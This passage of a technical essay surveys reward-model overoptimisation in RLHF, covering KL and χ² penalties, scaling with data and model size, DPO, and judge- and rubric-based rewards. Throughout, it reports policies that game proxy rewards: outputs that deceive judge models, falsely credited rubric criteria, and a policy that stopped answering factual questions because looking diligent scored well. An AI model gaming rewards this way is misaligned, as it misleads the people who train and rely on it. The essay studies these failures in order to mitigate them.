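At first, nearly all the probability that leaves ordinary answers goes to good ones, because good answers are a hundred times more common than exploits. But each reduction in λ raises the ratio of exploits to good answers by the same factor as the ratio of good answers to ordinary ones. Once few ordinary answers remain, probability moves mainly from good answers to exploits. Gold reward peaks at λ ≈ 0.40, when only about one response in fifteen is an exploit. As λ approaches zero, the policy produces only exploits, at a KL distance of 6.9 nats and a gold reward of −2.

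The fall stops at −2, the worst gold reward available, whereas the fitted formulas never level off.

The example also shows why a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor guide to how much optimisation it can withstand. Bakshi and Bose found the same in simulated robots. Their reward models agreed with 75% to 97% of held-out labels, yet harder search cut the true return by up to 76%. In one task, a policy that imitated demonstrations got a robot arm to open a drawer in all 10 runs. When a planner started from that policy and searched hard against a reward model trained on human labels, the arm failed to open it in all 20 runs.

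Rare failures aren't the only way for errors to depend on gold reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a proxy that is right on average at every level of quality. The gold reward is normal with standard deviation 1. Responses with gold reward between −1 and 1 get a random error with standard deviation 2, and the rest get no error at all. Average gold reward is about 0.74 among responses with a proxy reward of at least 1, but only 0.34 among those with at least 3, because most of the high scores now belong to mediocre responses with lucky errors. (Kwa and colleagues state that the average tends to 0 at very high thresholds. It actually tends to 1, since the best of the mediocre responses need the least luck, but it would grow without limit if the noise were independent.)

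### Heavy-tailed errors

Independent errors can still undo the gain if their distribution is heavy-tailed, which means that the chance of an error exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, exp(−tx), as x grows. Incomes and stock market returns are the usual examples of heavy-tailed distributions, while normal distributions are light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the initial policy and has a finite average, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL distance below ε. If the gold reward is light-tailed, then as ε shrinks, its average under these policies approaches a value no higher than its average under the initial policy. They use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL distance and no real improvement.

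For example, suppose the chance that a response's proxy reward exceeds t is 1/t³. One response in a billion then scores above 1,000, and those responses average 1,500. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average proxy reward by 15. Its KL distance from the initial policy is only 0.15 nats, because 99% of its output is unchanged. A policy that instead produces responses scoring above a million one time in 100,000 also gains 15, at a distance of just 0.0003 nats. If the proxy reward were normally distributed, the same gain would require more KL as the threshold rises, because extreme responses become rare so quickly.

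The theorem assumes that each token simply extends the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text, both of which are true of ordinary RLHF. It does not require the error to be independent of the gold reward. But it shows only that these policies exist. Kwa and colleagues say that whether training finds them depends on how it proceeds, and they think it more likely that proxy reward and KL distance would both keep growing.

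Another of their theorems comes closer to explaining the rise and fall. Suppose we select responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, and the error is independent of the gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average gold reward of the selected responses returns to that of the initial policy. It can't fall below that level, because a response with higher gold reward needs less error to reach the threshold. So independent heavy-tailed errors can explain why a gain in gold reward disappears, but not why a policy ends up worse than it started.

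Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed rewards. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The rewards for the chat responses looked approximately normal. The smaller model's rewards for random tokens did too, but the larger model's were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would be at a KL distance of 13 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 in reward.

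This is evidence against heavy tails, but not proof, because nobody can search all possible responses. A model with a length limit has a finite number of responses, so its reward can't strictly be heavy-tailed. The relevant question is whether the reward behaves as if it were heavy-tailed over the range that training reaches.

If the reward model's error has light tails, gold reward can fall only if error and quality are statistically dependent. Kwa and colleagues explain the curves of Gao and colleagues this way, but leave open the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

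### What α and β might mean

Gao and colleagues suggest that each constant in their formulas reflects a different kind of error. The proxy reward is roughly linear in d, and they interpret the gap between its slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart.

This interpretation of α is exact in the normal example, where the proxy slope is √2 × √(σ² + τ²) and the gold slope is √2 × σ²/√(σ² + τ²). The gap between them is zero without noise and grows with τ. The interpretation extends naturally to the best-of-n formula, but not to the reinforcement learning formula, where α is not the initial slope. Other errors could produce the same gap. For example, if informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may reward length, and a policy can then add length without adding information. Gao and colleagues call this causal Goodhart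 and say it would look like regressional Goodhart in their experiments.

The interpretation of β is more speculative. Gao and colleagues write that they "expect" extremal Goodhart to be the main cause, and they argue for this largely by elimination. They did not measure whether gold reward fell because of responses unlike the training data, or compare the proxy's errors on common and rare responses. Larger reward models have a smaller β, which could be because they make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar responses, or because they make smaller errors in cases like the mediocre-response example. Gao and colleagues do rule out deliberate manipulation of the reward model by the policy, because their models were too weak for it.

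### Why χ² divergence limits the failure

In the three-type example, going from λ = 0.4 to λ = 0.25 roughly triples the KL distance, from 0.85 to 2.66 nats, while the share of exploits goes from 7% to 32%. The χ² divergence in the last column increases sixteenfold. It is

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = average, over responses drawn from π₀, of (π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) − 1)²

KL takes the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a response that becomes 300 times as likely contributes a factor of only log 300, or about 5.7. χ² uses the ratio itself, so it penalises a policy much more than KL does for making very rare responses common. The reward model has had the least training on those responses.

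There is a precise reason to prefer it. Let the error be proxy reward minus gold reward, and let s be its standard deviation on the initial policy's responses. Bakshi and Bose show that, for any policy, the gold gain differs from the proxy gain by at most

s × √χ²

The difference is the average over π₀ of (π/π₀ − 1) × (error − average error). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most the product of the two factors' standard deviations. In the example, the error's standard deviation s is 0.126, and at λ = 0.25 the bound is 1.29 and the actual difference is 1.27. No similar bound is possible using only KL and s, because the error can be huge in rare cases even when s is small. The earlier heavy-tailed policy is only 0.15 nats from its starting point but has a χ² divergence of about 100,000.

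If the error is sub-Gaussian, the proof of the square-root ceiling also bounds it in terms of √KL. That bound is only as tight as the largest errors allow, even if they are rare.

Adding a χ² penalty also limits how far training can raise the probability of a single response more tightly than a KL penalty alone. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) compares the two limits. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a KL penalty lets the probability rise by a factor of up to about exp(R/λ), and adding a χ² penalty reduces this to about 1 + R/λ. For R = 2 and λ = 0.25, these factors are about 2,981 and 9.

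With only a χ² penalty, multiplied by ½ as in Huang and colleagues, the best gold reward in the three-type example is 0.94 instead of 0.41. The policy that achieves this gives good answers 98% of the time and exploits 2% of the time. It is 2.3 nats from the initial policy in KL, and at that same distance the KL-tilted policy has a gold reward of 0.09. Gold reward still peaks and then falls under the χ² penalty, because this policy also ends up producing only exploits if λ is small enough.

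The guarantees come with conditions. The bound is only useful if s is small, which means the proxy has to be good on the initial policy's responses in the first place. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes this part of its definition of a proxy, requiring a correlation with the true reward under a base policy, and counts a policy as reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the base. Average traffic speed, for example, is a reasonable proxy for commute times under typical human driving. When the correlation is ρ and both rewards are measured in standard deviations, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument guarantees a gold gain of at least

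ρ × proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²

In the three-type example, this guarantees an improvement at λ = 0.4 but not at λ = 0.25, where gold reward has fallen below its starting value.

Huang and colleagues prove a stronger result for a method that trains directly on preference pairs. With enough pairs, the trained policy is nearly as good as any policy the data cover well, meaning one with a small χ² divergence from the initial policy. They assume the pairs came from the initial policy, people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the network can represent the optimal policy, and rewards are bounded. The guarantee weakens exponentially as the range of rewards grows. The best penalty strength depends on quantities nobody knows in advance, but a default strength still gives a somewhat weaker guarantee.

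A χ² penalty makes the policy cautious, because it penalises a rare response whether it is an exploit or a brilliant answer. In the robot experiments, Bakshi and Bose set the strength of the penalty from 100 ranked pairs of plans. It was the safest fix they tested, but on two robot-arm tasks the search achieved 86% to 94% of the return of the planner's starting policy, so it still did slightly worse than no search. The method also can't detect a bias that the reward model shares with the person who ranks the pairs.

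## What moves the peak of the curve?

If errors in the proxy reward model make gold reward fall, a more accurate proxy should delay the fall. Developers can make the proxy more accurate by making it larger, training it on more comparisons, or collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. Policy size could matter too, since a more capable policy might find the proxy's errors sooner.

### Reward-model size

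In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues varied only the size of the proxy. With best-of-n, both constants in the fitted formula, α and β, changed smoothly with proxy size. With reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted all the proxies, while β fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count.

α is the gold reward at a KL distance of 1 nat, so if α is the same for a small and a large reward model, both do equally well at that distance. The large model gives a higher gold reward only at larger KL distances.

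The KL at the peak is exp(2α/β − 2), so it is very sensitive to β. Suppose a run's gold reward peaks at 10 nats, and a larger reward model reduces β by 10% without changing α. The peak then moves to 16.1 nats, so the policy can go 61% further in KL before gold reward starts to fall, but the gold reward at the peak rises by only 14%.

Larger judge models also produce better policies. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each judge picked the better of two stories. A 32-billion-parameter judge served as the gold standard, and its choices determined each policy's Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses. When judges gave a verdict immediately, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak gold rating of 1,488 with the 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 with the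 8-billion one and 1,719 with the 14-billion one. It can therefore help to use a judge larger than the policy it trains. The pattern was less regular when judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

These results are better evidence about the height of the peak than about its position. The three runs with immediate verdicts reached their highest gold ratings between steps 420 and 460, but measurements stopped at about step 460, so the ratings might have kept rising.

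### The amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons, mostly with a 12-million-parameter proxy. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences, and optimizing against them produced little gain. Above that, more data always helped, and larger reward models generally improved faster.

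Gao and colleagues tested whether the small datasets failed only because they gave the reward model too few training steps. They trained on 2,000 comparisons four times over, which takes as many steps as training on 8,000 once. A reward model that performs at chance has a validation loss of log 2, or about 0.693, and lower is better.

| Training data | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, once | 0.686 |
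| 2,000 comparisons, four times | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, once | 0.655 |

Training the reward models repeatedly on the same comparisons did not change the gold reward, so improving it required new comparisons.

The amount of training data had a less regular effect on α and β than reward-model size did, and Gao and colleagues did not find a formula for it. They suspected that validation loss might capture both effects, so that two reward models with equal loss would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of training data. Their best-of-1,000 results weakly supported this.

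Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version that agreed with 79.2% of the gold judge's validation labels produced a better policy than the later version that agreed with 82.3%. Those labels were for stories written by people, but during policy training the judge had to compare stories written by the changing policy.

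### Policy size

Policy size barely changed the location of the peak in experiments by Gao and colleagues, although a larger policy might be expected to exploit the reward model sooner. They compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, first against a 12-million-parameter proxy and then against a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL distance. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. After the same number of steps, the larger policy had a lower KL distance.

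One proposed explanation treats the trained policy as the initial policy tilted toward higher reward. If a larger initial policy only imitates the people who wrote the demonstrations better, the tilting would have a better starting point but wouldn't be stronger. However, the experiments compared only two policy sizes, so they could easily have missed a trend.

Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked earlier when a 4-billion-parameter judge reasoned before giving its verdict. Gold ratings peaked around step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy, around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter policy, and near the end of the run for policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. When the judge gave its verdict without reasoning first, the 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving until about step 450.

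This does not directly contradict the earlier result, because these peaks are measured in training steps, not KL. The KL records from these runs aren't reliable enough to convert steps into nats, and the larger policy may have moved further per step. Whatever the explanation, a stopping step chosen on a small policy could be well past the peak for a large one.

### A limit set by the data

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose a law for the effect of data, which Gao and colleagues had been unable to find. Their simplified model has a large collection of responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response has probability p of being admissible, meaning that it is a possible answer to a given prompt.

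A dataset records which response is better in M pairs. Whoever chooses the pairs knows neither the rewards nor which prompt will come up later. The policy then sees the comparisons and the admissible responses, and picks one. It may move an average KL distance of at most K from an initial policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Under these assumptions, its gain in gold reward is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

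When K is the smaller term, this is the square-root ceiling on any policy's gain. The other term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data give no information about the rest, so their expected reward remains μ. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are admissible for a new prompt, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of these.

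To bound the average reward of that best response, let Z be its gain over μ, or zero if no compared response is both admissible and better than μ. For any t > 0, the average of exp(tZ) is at most the sum of the averages for the individual responses, plus 1 for the zero case:

average of exp(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM × exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2)

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

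and the best choice of t makes the right-hand side σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The quantity p measures how much comparisons made for one prompt help with another. If every prompt had its own set of good answers, p would be tiny and most comparisons would be useless for a new prompt. Nobody can read p off a real dataset, but an invented value shows how slowly the limit on gain grows with more data. If p = 0.001, increasing the data tenfold, from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons, raises the maximum gain by about 25%, from 2.87σ to 3.58σ.

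Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget K should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget would waste some of the information in the data, and a larger one would risk overoptimization. At that rate, each doubling of the dataset justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra KL distance.

They also show that a policy can get reasonably close to the ceiling. Their method compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which takes at most M comparisons and gives their complete ranking. For a new prompt, it draws up to e^K of the admissible ranked responses at random and picks the highest. The gain is proportional to √min{K, log(p√(2M))}. For large budgets, this is below the ceiling by a factor of at most about √2, since log √M is half of log M. The ceiling also applies to noisy labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, although noise reduces the gain this method guarantees.

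The theorem does not explain why gold reward falls. The proxy in the construction gives each response its expected gold reward, given all the comparisons. Its scores are therefore right on average for any policy based on those comparisons, so a larger K never lowers expected gold reward. Gold reward levels off in this model, whereas with trained reward models it often turns down. The theorem supports the claim that extra distance beyond log(pM) cannot raise the ceiling, but the warning that it may lower gold reward comes from experiments.

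### How well the data law fits

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter chat model and paired them up, giving 300 comparisons per prompt. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by raising the number of prompts from two to 1,000. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when developers collect more comparisons on the same prompts.

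They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They optimized against it using best-of-n, with n up to 8,192 (a KL distance of about 8 nats), and tilting, which they computed exactly on the same responses. They recorded each proxy's highest gold gain at any strength of optimization, then fitted a + b√(log M) to these maxima across ten datasets of different sizes.

With the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy and best-of-n, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for a formula linear in √M and 57.1% for one linear in M. The returns to data therefore clearly diminish faster than a square-root law predicts. But a + b log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from this formula.

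The results for tilting show where the test could detect a difference in accuracy between the two. A small p-value is evidence that they differ.

| Proxy | Labels | R² for √log M | R² for log M | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.708 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| 4 billion | exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.002 |

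The test also favoured √log M for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy when the labels were exact. Label noise, which reversed about a third of the labels, made the comparison inconclusive in every row that included it.

The two formulas are hard to separate because log M only goes from 6.4 to 12.6 between M = 600 and M = 300,000, and over that range its square root is nearly linear in log M. If the two curves agree at both ends, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. The experiment is strong evidence that peak gold reward grows roughly logarithmically with data, but weaker evidence for the square root.

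The fitted law is also hard to reconcile with a threshold at 2,000 comparisons, because it puts more than a fifth of the total rise between 600 and 2,000. Gao and colleagues saw almost no benefit in that range. Their reward models were generally much smaller, which may explain the difference.

This test doesn't fully check the advice about K, for two reasons. The fits are for the height of the peak, so they don't directly test whether the KL distance at the peak grows like log(pM). Aouad and colleagues also did not train a policy. Both methods choose among responses that the initial policy had already written, while reinforcement learning can reach responses that no sample of 8,192 would contain.

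### Fresh labels during training

In all of these experiments, the policy moves away from the responses that the reward model or judge learned from, while that model stays fixed. Developers can instead pause policy training, collect labels on the current policy's responses, train a new reward model and then resume. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict how much this would help.

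Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k rounds, each of length d/k. One round adds

(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k))

to the gold reward. Since log(d/k) is log d − log k, all k rounds together add

d(α − β log d + β log k)

This exceeds the gain from a single round of length d by βd log k. The prediction assumes that α and β are the same in every round, so each new reward model has to be as good around the current policy as the first one was around the initial policy. It also assumes that the distances add up across rounds. That is plausible because d grew roughly in proportion to training steps, but if successive rounds changed unrelated aspects of the policy, the total distance would be shorter than their sum.

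At the distance where a single-round run peaks, its gain is βd. The formula predicts that relabelling over k rounds adds log k times that gain at the same distance, or 69% more with two rounds and 139% more with four. The peak also moves to a d that is k times as large, so four rounds would multiply the KL distance at the peak by 16 and the best gold reward by four. The predicted gain grows without limit as rounds are added, which can't be right. Gao and colleagues point out that the formula must fail for very short rounds, where its slope becomes infinite.

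Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of relabelling with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and proxies with 70 or 160 million parameters. In each round, they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy with 6,000 steps of PPO. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the initial policy kept a positive gold reward even at high KL distances.

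The most effective approach was to train each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far and restart the policy from the initial policy. Part of the improvement comes from having four times as much data. But when Wolf and colleagues trained the reward model only on the latest round's labels, about as many as in the first round, the collapse still disappeared. Labels on the optimized policy's own responses therefore help even when the reward model isn't trained on more labels in total. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

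Gao and colleagues' prediction assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, and that approach did worst. A policy that had overoptimized in an early round did not recover, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The formula may still hold for short rounds, because 6,000 steps took these policies well past their peaks before the new labels arrived. Wolf and colleagues did not test the predicted βd log k, but they stress the importance of early stopping when continuing from a previous policy.

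Much more frequent updates may work better. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the policy as new labels arrived. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched ordinary RLHF trained on a fixed set of 200,000. Fresh labels explain only part of this tenfold reduction in labels, because the method also estimates the reward model's uncertainty, uses it to choose informative comparisons, and adds a small positive amount to each reward signal. The √log M limit does not rule out such a reduction, since its proof assumes that nobody uses information about rewards to choose which responses to compare.

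## Does the curve appear in newer models and with judge or rubric rewards?

Gao and colleagues fitted their curves to GPT-3 models trained on reward models that return a single number. Developers now also train on preference pairs without a reward model, on the scores of judge models, on rubrics, and on answer keys that contain mistakes. Gold reward starts to fall late in training in many of these settings, though not all. Most of the newer studies plot it against training steps instead of KL distance, so they don't show the KL distance at which it starts to fall.

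### Preference pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It solves the tilted policy's formula for the reward and puts the result into the Bradley–Terry model. That model uses only gaps in reward, so the constant Z(x) cancels, and the probability of a person's choice depends on the policy alone:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ[log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x))]))

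Training adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The coefficient λ still limits how far the policy moves, because with a smaller λ the probabilities must change more to express the same preference.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested whether quality still falls when there is no separate reward model to exploit. It used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which put the same quantity into different loss functions. The experiments covered models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of λ on the Reddit summarisation task. The gold reward was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset, plotted against KL distance.

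With all three methods, performance rose and then fell as KL distance grew. Runs with a weak penalty did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse as their KL distance kept growing. Correcting for summary length changed the curve but did not remove the fall. However, IPO with the largest model showed little or no fall. DPO's loss always shrinks a little when the gap between two responses widens, so training keeps widening it. IPO aims for a fixed gap, and at the same λ it generally ended at a smaller KL distance.

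The smallest model moved furthest from its initial policy and got worse almost immediately. This can be reconciled with the 2022 result that policy size barely affects the peak, because in DPO the same network is both the policy and the reward model. A larger policy is therefore also a larger reward model, and larger reward models were more resistant to overoptimization in the 2022 results.

The logarithmic formula fitted these win rates much better than a quadratic in KL, but about as well as a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula. The results support putting d on the horizontal axis, but don't show whether the logarithmic or best-of-n formula fits better.

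### A plateau instead of a fall

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) also plotted gold reward against d in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* and found almost no fall. They built policies and proxy reward models from Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The gold reward was the average score of two 8-billion-parameter reward models, which had also labelled the proxies' training pairs. For each of the four combinations of policy and proxy, they did three reinforcement learning runs of 600 steps each, with λ = 0.005.

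Proxy reward rose throughout, while gold reward levelled off. In the first run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. Across the four combinations, gold reward fell by only 0.00 to 0.10 standard deviations from its peak to the end of training, even though the policies finished 112 to 261 nats from their initial policies. In the first round of Wolf and colleagues' relabelling experiments, where the proxies were about a tenth of the size, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats.

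Wang and colleagues looked for a fall in gold reward but didn't find one using best-of-n with up to 256 samples, a KL distance of about 4.5 nats. They then turned to reinforcement learning, and chose 600 training steps after a pilot run showed no clear overoptimization.

They attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. In an exploratory run with λ = 0.001, gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.007 at λ = 0.01 and 0.05. This is weak evidence, since each stronger penalty had only one run and 0.067 is within the range of the main experiments. The flat top of the curve may be part of the explanation, since a run that ends soon after its peak would look much like a plateau.

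Even without a fall, a growing share of the proxy gain had no gold gain behind it. Wang and colleagues measure this share with a capture index:

capture index = 1 − (gold gain / proxy gain)

Both gains are measured in standard deviations. The index is 0 if the gold reward has risen as much as the proxy reward, and 1 if the gold reward hasn't risen at all. In the Qwen–Qwen run, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. The averages for the four combinations at step 600 ranged from 0.41 to 0.66.

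Ordinary noise in the proxy would give a constant index. In the earlier example with normal distributions, gold reward gains ρ times as much as proxy reward, so the index is 1 − ρ at every distance. The proxies in this experiment had a correlation of about 0.71 with the gold reward, which predicts an index of 0.29. Best-of-n came close to that at 4 nats, with values between 0.24 and 0.37. The comparison is rough, because the formula needs the correlation among responses to a single prompt. But under reinforcement learning the index climbed during training, which suggests that the policy was learning to produce the proxy's errors and wasn't just selecting for noise.

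Some of those errors did damage that barely shows in the gold curve. The Llama proxy gave high scores to responses that appeared diligent, such as those explaining how to look something up. Before reinforcement learning, the Llama policy answered 35% of a set of factual questions correctly. After training against the Llama proxy, it answered 2% correctly and gave no answer to 98%. The gold curve averages reward over 500 other prompts, on which the same policy's reward fell by at most a tenth of a standard deviation.

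### Judge models as the reward

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2022 synthetic setup with judge models, some of which reasoned before giving a score. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, which scored each response from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 of these scores, then used each judge to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Their plots have training steps rather than KL distance on the horizontal axis.

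With judges that gave a score straight away, gold reward rose and then fell. Most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from the gold judge dropped severely. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, as larger reward models had in 2022. But even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall, and neither did a KL penalty.

The judges that reasoned first were trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning (distillation), and then trained with reinforcement learning. Policies trained on these judges improved slowly under the gold judge for 700 to 1,000 steps, then rose quickly to very high scores and stayed there. Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that the policies earned these scores with outputs that deceive judge models, including GPT-4.1, which was not used in training.

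A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses did not predict which curve it would produce. Liu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure this agreement, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
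| 4 billion, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasoning, distillation first | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 8 billion, reasoning, distillation first | 89.3 | High |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than a point in agreement, yet they produced opposite results. Gold reward still fell with the judge that had the highest agreement, which was given the gold judge's rubrics.

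### When the gold judge is wrong too

A gold score that keeps rising can mean that the responses are improving, or that the gold judge makes the same mistakes as the training judge. Distillation makes the second more likely, because a training judge that copies the gold judge's reasoning probably copies its weaknesses too. A policy that exploits those weaknesses then raises both scores.

This makes a falling gold curve easier to interpret than a rising one. If gold reward falls while proxy reward rises, the two disagree about the policy's latest responses, so at least one of them is wrong. If both keep rising, they could both be right or both be wrong, and the plot would look the same. A second judge model helps only if it doesn't share the first judge's weakness, and GPT-4.1 shared it. Liu and colleagues discovered the problem by reading the outputs.

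Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments show a clear fall in gold reward, again plotted by training step. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with a judge of the same size that reasoned before giving its verdict. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's Elo rating from the training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the gold judge fell from 803 to 502.

The two judges' ratings are on separate scales, so 1,972 and 502 can't be compared directly. But a gap between two ratings from the same judge can be converted into a probability of winning, 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400)). The ratings from the policy's own judge imply that the version at step 460 would win 72% of comparisons with the version at step 320, while the gold judge's ratings imply it would win 15%. Ratings fluctuate between checkpoints (the gold rating fell by 76 points in the last ten steps alone), but the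 gold rating's 300-point drop between steps 320 and 460 is much larger.

Across eight matched pairs of runs in these experiments, policies trained with a reasoning judge lost an average of 130 gold points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with a judge that gave only a verdict. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges, however, had seemed to prevent the fall. The results may differ because of how the judges were trained. Raychev and colleagues used reinforcement learning alone, without giving their reasoning judges the gold judge's reasoning to copy, and judges trained that way led to a fall in Liu and colleagues' runs too.

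Liu and colleagues also used a gold judge that reasons before scoring, while Raychev and colleagues used one that does not. In both studies, the judges that worked most like the gold judge produced the policies it rated highest. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that this resemblance might explain part of their verdict-only judges' advantage.

Their own checks give reason for caution about the ratings. A different judge, with 235 billion parameters, compared the best stories from the two kinds of run and chose the one from the verdict-only run in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. At the peak of one verdict-only run, 94% of the stories began with the same line. A judge that sees only two stories for one prompt at a time is unlikely to detect this repetition.

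### Rubric rewards

A rubric for a medical question might include one criterion that the answer names a particular test and another that it tells the patient when to seek urgent care. A model called the verifier decides whether the answer meets each criterion. If every criterion has a positive weight, the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria.

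Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy this way on medical and science questions. One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which agreed with reference judgements on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science ones. The other used gpt-oss-120b, which agreed on 92% in both subjects. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, provided the gold reward using the same rubrics. The horizontal axis was again training steps.

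With the weaker verifier, training reward rose sharply, while the panel's reward rose much less and then levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the policy had gained credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. They calculated what share of this new credit, by weight, was false, meaning that all three panel members rejected it. During training, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine.

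The verifier's mistakes were mostly mundane. It accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the responses never made, or gave credit for being on topic. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training, so the policy seems to have triggered more of the same errors rather than new kinds.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the score did fall for the policy trained with the weaker verifier. It peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger verifier kept improving and finished at 0.316, and its training reward stayed close to the panel's reward. Even so, the panel unanimously rejected 15% to 28% of its newly credited criteria throughout training. The stronger verifier is the same model that Liu and colleagues used as their gold judge.

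Whether this better run improved on the initial policy depends on the choice of gold reward. With the rubrics, the panel of three models rated the trained medical policy higher than the initial one on 86% of prompts. Without them, the same panel rated the initial policy higher on 78%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate, 1.10 points less relevant and 2.91 points less concise.

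Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the rubrics leave out. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 9% went to checking that statements were true or that something unwanted was absent. During training, the policy went from meeting 28% of the first kind of criteria to meeting 43%, while its share of the second kind fell slightly, from 52% to 50%. It is much harder to list every way an answer could mislead than to list what a good answer should mention. A better verifier still reduced the overall loss of quality, as judged without rubrics, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

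The judgements without rubrics may also be wrong. They come from models, and the largest loss was in conciseness, which a patient with a serious question might trade for completeness. But the loss of accuracy is harder to excuse, and a curve of rubric scores would not have shown it.

### Evidence that imperfect rewards are good enough

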